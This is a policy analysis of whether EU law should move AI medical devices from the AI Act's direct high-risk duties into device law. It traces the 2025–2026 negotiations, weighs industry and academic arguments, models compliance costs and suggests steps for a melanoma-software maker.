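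These problems rarely reach incident databases. According to Afdideh and colleagues, Babic and colleagues found 943 adverse event reports for 823 AI devices in the FDA's database from 2010 to 2023, an average of just over one per device in 14 years. They judged the system insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective, partly because drift does not count as an adverse event. The low number is therefore weak evidence of safety, as are the recall figures for American AI devices. Periodic reports could reveal declines that reports of single cases miss if they gave current sensitivity and specificity for each patient group, but the MDR does not expressly require those figures.

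## Whether device law should replace the AI Act's direct duties

From August 2028, the manufacturer of the melanoma software must meet the AI Act's high-risk duties as well as the MDR. The European Commission wants to end this overlap by moving the MDR and IVDR from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I. Lawmakers rejected this move in the Digital Omnibus negotiations in May 2026, but it is also part of the device revision proposal, which they are still negotiating.

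### What the move would change

A device that needs a notified body would still count as high-risk under Article 6(1), because that article covers both sections of Annex I. But for high-risk products under Section B, Article 2(2) applies little of the Act beyond the classification rule, the provisions for carrying AI requirements into product laws, and the Commission's duty to review the Act. The high-risk label would therefore have almost no direct consequences for manufacturers or hospitals.

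The European Commission described what would replace the AI Act's direct duties in recital 23 of its proposal. It "may" lay down AI requirements under device law "where needed", taking into account Chapter III, Section 2 of the AI Act, which covers the system itself, including its training data, logging and human oversight. It would use delegated acts, which supplement or amend details of a law, or implementing acts, which set uniform conditions for applying it. The recital contains no deadline, and "may" leaves the Commission free to adopt nothing.

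The table compares the two regimes, assuming that the Commission has not yet adopted any AI requirements under device law.

| Duty | Section A, from August 2028 | Section B, before new requirements | In recital 23's plan for later rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Search for gaps and biases, and reduce them | Clinical data must represent the intended use | Yes |
| Logging | Automatic records of events | Identifiers that trace the device | Yes |
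| Information for users | Accuracy and, where appropriate, results for particular groups | Purpose, performance and risks | Yes |
| Human oversight | A design that lets people override or stop the system | A design that reduces user error | Yes |
| Robustness | Defences against manipulated data | Reliable performance and IT security | Yes |
| Fundamental rights | Part of risk management | No express duty | Yes |
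| Quality system | Specific procedures for managing data | General procedures | No |
| Hospitals | Oversight, monitoring and storage of logs | No comparable duties | No |
| Breaches of fundamental rights | The manufacturer reports them | No duty to report them under device law | No |
| Notified bodies | Must have AI expertise | Must have AI expertise | Yes, as a separate condition |

Hospitals' duties would be the hardest to restore. They are in Section 3 of the same chapter, which the recital does not mention. Under the EU treaties, a delegated act can change only non-essential parts of a law, so new duties for hospitals would probably need ordinary legislation.

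Article 2(2) limits the Act only for high-risk systems. If courts read it literally, a medical chatbot in class I would still have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, while one in class IIa would not. Lawmakers presumably don't want this, and they could prevent it by keeping the disclosure duty for all devices.

### The negotiations since November 2025

| Date | Decision | Place of the MDR and IVDR |
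|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2025 | Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus | Section A, with a later starting date |
| 16 December 2025 | Commission proposes the device revision | Section B |
| 13 March 2026 | Council adopts its position on the Omnibus | Section A |
| Late March 2026 | Parliament adopts its position on the Omnibus | Section B |
| 7 May 2026 | Parliament and Council agree on the Omnibus | Section A |
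| 3 December 2026 | Parliament's health committee votes on the device revision | Probably Section B |
| 8 December 2026 | Council adopts its position on the device revision | Unclear from public descriptions |

The Commission proposed both arrangements within four weeks. Parliament then went further than either proposal and voted to empty Section A, which would also have moved the laws on products such as toys and lifts. IPN's *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”* identifies this as Amendment 44 and dates the vote to 26 March, while a Council document gives 25 March.

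That document, Council of the European Union's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), is a restricted note from 17 April that the news service Table.Briefings published. In it, the Council's Presidency reported that no government supported Parliament's change. It warned that the sectors concerned would be "largely exempted from the high-risk rules" for the foreseeable future. The Presidency offered Parliament five concessions instead:

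- Commission acts to limit the AI Act where a product law already has similar AI requirements;
- guidelines on combining the procedures of the two laws;
- a narrower definition of a safety component;
- confirmation that risk management need not cover risks the AI system does not affect;
- confirmation that manufacturers keep their choice of assessment procedure.

The Presidency also asked governments how much further they would go. The most generous option was to move some laws, such as the one on machinery, to Section B, and the final deal moved machinery there. The law firm Taylor Wessing confirms that devices received no such exemption. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) attributes the exemption for industrial AI to sustained pressure from Germany. If that is right, the different treatment of machines and devices reflects political bargaining at least as much as any judgement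 about the two product laws.

MedTech Europe announced on the day of the deal that it would pursue the same aim through the device revision. It found more support among governments there. The Council of the EU recorded in its June progress report that several governments favoured a single framework for AI devices. This may not contradict the April note, which covered every product law in Section A. Some governments wanted to add to the Commission's proposed powers to set AI requirements, but governments also questioned several of the new powers to amend requirements through delegated acts. Those doubts matter because Section B would depend on such powers to replace the lost duties.

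Parliament's health committee adopted its amendments on 3 December. According to RAPS, they largely retain the Commission's proposal, and the TÜV-Verband responded by warning about exemptions from the AI Act. Both statements suggest that the committee kept the move to Section B, but they are too general to show whether it set a deadline for new AI requirements or made them compulsory.

Five days later, health ministers agreed on a compromise drafted by the Irish Presidency, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026). The Brussels Times reports that the Council plans to streamline the rules for devices that use AI, which could mean a move to Section B or fewer overlapping duties within Section A. The TÜV-Verband criticised the Council's position for lowering AI safety requirements. This suggests that the plan is more likely to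 reduce duties than just merge paperwork, though either legal route could reduce them.

Until Parliament and the Council agree on a revised law and it takes effect, devices remain in Section A.

### The case for a single procedure

The case for Section B is that assessors cannot judge a medical algorithm apart from its device and clinical use. Olbrechts (2026), in *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, makes this argument for MedTech Europe using the example of a glucose monitor with AI. If the algorithm misreads the sensor, the patient may inject the wrong dose of insulin, so the same assessors should examine the sensor, the algorithm and the medical consequences. Olbrechts also points out that makers of software that detects cancer in tissue samples must already demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale.

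The German industry association ZVEI adds, in E-HEALTH-COM (2026), that the MDR would then describe the whole assessment procedure, which would avoid contradictions between the two laws. For example, the two laws apply different tests to a planned retraining. A single law would also spare manufacturers from checking two sets of definitions whenever lawmakers amend one of them.

But part of this case would apply equally under Section A. Olbrechts warns of a "separate conformity pathway" for AI, though the Act already places the AI checks inside the device assessment, with one notified body and one technical file. Assessors who know medicine would therefore do the work under either section. Olbrechts acknowledges that AI expertise varies between notified bodies and supports specific criteria for that expertise, which the Commission's proposal also includes.

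Olbrechts writes that AI devices would remain fully subject to the Act's relevant requirements after the move. Under Article 2(2), this would be true only once lawmakers or the Commission had written those requirements into device law. Olbrechts wants this done with clear starting dates, and wants the new rules to reflect Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. This goes further than the Commission's recital, because Section 3 contains duties for manufacturers and hospitals. MedTech Europe also listed the "timely inclusion of AI requirements" among the parts of the proposal that lawmakers should strengthen. The industry's best argument therefore supports a more demanding version of the move than the Commission proposed.

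### The case for keeping the direct duties

In March 2026, shortly before Parliament's vote on the Omnibus, the legal scholars Hannah van Kolfschooten, Barry Solaiman and Daria Onitiu argued the opposite in the brief for Health Action International, which campaigns on access to medicines and health policy. They argue that the AI Act's requirements are already law, whereas equivalent requirements in the MDR and IVDR would depend on future acts and standards of unknown date and content.

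The scholars also stress that many risks arise when a product is used. A hospital may integrate a sound product poorly into its routines, or its doctors may not know when to question a result. The AI Act gives hospitals duties to prevent such problems, while device law mainly addresses manufacturers. The scholars expect the move to complicate the law, because each sector would have its own version of the AI rules on its own timetable. The Council's Presidency gave a similar reason for opposing Parliament's broader change.

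The German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) warned in July of legal uncertainty and weaker patient protection between the end of the old duties and the start of new ones. It wants lawmakers either to drop the move or to write the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2 and Article 26's duties for hospitals into the MDR. The hospital duties would fall on the institutions where many of its members work, which makes its support for them more credible.

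Testing companies take the same side. In *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (September 2026), TÜV-Verband warned of a "Sektor-Exit" (sector exit), in which devices would leave the AI Act under cover of the device reform. Its members have an interest in keeping the AI requirements, since they would have less to assess without them, but the doctors reach a similar conclusion without that interest.

### How much the duties overlap

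Device law has close equivalents to the AI Act's duties on risk management and quality management, so the industry's complaint is right about those. The scholars are right about the search for bias in training data, automatic logging and the duties of hospitals, because device law has no close equivalents for them.

The May deal has weakened the argument that only Section B can remove the duplication. Under the Omnibus, the Commission must limit overlapping requirements by August 2027, so it can remove duplicate duties one by one and keep the rest.

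Both routes rely on the Commission to act. If it failed to, manufacturers would do some work twice under Section A, while under Section B, duties with no equivalent in device law would disappear. The loss of duties would be worse, because manufacturers can reuse one document for both laws, but patients can't make up for a search for bias that nobody carried out.

### Whether the Commission would act in time

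The scholars argued in March that the AI Act's safeguards must apply immediately, but the Omnibus has since postponed them for devices until August 2028. Moving devices to Section B would therefore remove no high-risk duty that protects patients today. Any gap would begin in August 2028 and last until new requirements applied under device law.

If the revised device law takes effect in July 2027, the Commission takes 18 months to adopt AI requirements, and manufacturers get two years to comply, the requirements would apply from January 2031, almost two and a half years later than under Section A. The Commission could shorten this delay by starting work before lawmakers finish. Olbrechts accepts that the delay is a real risk and urges the Commission to move quickly.

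Past delays give some reason for doubt. The Commission's guidelines on high-risk classification and the standards for the AI Act were both late, and lawmakers have extended the transitional periods for older devices several times. Late standards would also cause problems under Section A, as supporters of Section B can fairly point out, but the duties there would still apply from a fixed date, and manufacturers would have to find their own ways to meet them.

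Lawmakers could close the gap and still adopt a single procedure. They could write the AI requirements into the revised MDR and IVDR, as the German doctors propose, or delay the move until the Commission's replacement rules apply. The second option would give the Commission and industry a reason to finish the rules quickly. Industry has little reason to oppose either option if it wants the same protection in a simpler form.

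### Whether device law protects fundamental rights

The scholars say that device law, as a model of safety and performance, does not fully cover biased training data, opaque systems or unequal results between groups of patients. This is partly too pessimistic, because the melanoma software's low sensitivity for patients with dark skin is also a problem of clinical performance, and a notified body can act on it under the MDR. But the notified body has to notice the gap first, and the AI Act requires the manufacturer to look for it.

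Other problems are harder to treat as failures of safety. A hospital might use software to rank patients for a scarce treatment by how many years they are likely to gain from it. The predictions could be accurate for everyone and still put many disabled patients near the bottom of the list. The device would perform as declared, so an assessor might have no clear reason to object under the MDR. The AI Act would require the manufacturer to consider the risk to these patients' rights during development.

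General laws on data protection and discrimination would still apply, but they mostly help people who know or suspect that someone has wronged them. A patient who receives a low rank may never learn how the software produced it.

The Commission does little to answer the scholars in its account of how the proposal would affect rights. It lists physical and mental integrity, data protection, the freedom to conduct a business, property and access to preventive care. It does not list the right to non-discrimination, although the AI Act duties that would no longer apply directly include checking for discriminatory bias. The list is not meant to be complete, so the omission does not prove that the Commission ignored the question, but the list gives little reason to assume that device law will protect this right equally well.

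### What double compliance costs

The Commission estimates that its simplification measures would save more than €3 billion a year. This total includes savings from changes such as certificates without expiry dates and less frequent reports, so it does not show how much would come from moving devices to Section B. MedTech Europe argues that parallel duties add complexity and may delay patients' access to new products. This is plausible, but MedTech Europe gives no cost figures for the examples it uses to support the move.

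No one can yet measure the cost from experience either, because the high-risk duties have never applied to devices. The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment for the proposal, explaining that it was proposing targeted simplifications with no viable alternatives. But the Omnibus contains an alternative for AI devices, since it keeps them in Section A and provides for removing overlapping requirements.

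The AI Act's total cost is also the wrong figure for this decision. Suppose its requirements cost the company behind the melanoma software €200,000, including €60,000 to repeat work the MDR requires.

| Outcome | Extra cost of AI requirements |
|---|---|
| Section A, with all duplicate work | €200,000 |
| Section A, without duplicate work | €140,000 |
| Section B, with equivalent requirements in device law | €140,000 |
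| Section B, with no new requirements | €0 |

In this example, Section B saves more than a streamlined Section A only if some of the additional protection is lost. A single law might still save money on legal advice and administration, which the example leaves out. But the industry can't claim the full €200,000 as a saving while promising to keep every safeguard.

The evidence so far better supports keeping devices in Section A, at least until lawmakers or the Commission have adopted equivalent requirements. The advantages of a single procedure are modest because one notified body already handles both laws. The main disadvantage of the Commission's version is an avoidable gap of unknown length.

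### What manufacturers can do now

A manufacturer should plan for Section A, since that is the law in force, but it can start with the work that would be useful under either outcome. For the melanoma software, the order might look like this:

| Work | Under Section A | Under Section B | When to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more melanomas from patients with dark skin | Needed for the search for bias | Supports the clinical evaluation | Now |
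| Record the source and labelling of training photographs | Required | Helps a notified body judge the test results | Now |
| Test whether dermatologists notice and reject wrong estimates | Supports human oversight | Supports the usability file | Now |
| Log events and the model version | Event logs required | Useful for surveillance and likely in later rules | At the next redesign |
| Explain to hospitals how to meet their AI Act duties | Needed in the instructions | Mostly unnecessary | Once the law is settled |
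| Add the AI Act to the declaration of conformity | Required | Probably unnecessary | Shortly before August 2028 |

The extra cases take the longest to collect. Including 200 melanoma cases from patients with dark skin, instead of 50, would halve the margin of error for this group, to about 7 percentage points. The company needs these data to improve the model and to persuade a careful notified body, whichever law requires them.

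The technical file should include an index that links each AI Act requirement to the test or document that meets it. If lawmakers move devices to Section B and the Commission later adopts similar requirements, the company can update the references without repeating the tests. The company should also ask its notified body whether it will apply for designation under the AI Act by January 2028, and for which technologies. The Commission's proposal would require AI expertise under Section B too, so a body without it is a risky choice in either case.

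Waiting for the negotiations to end could be worse for a company than preparing for a rule that later changes. If certification takes 18 months, a company that wants to sell new software from August 2028 must sign a contract with a notified body by February 2027, when Parliament and the Council may still be negotiating.
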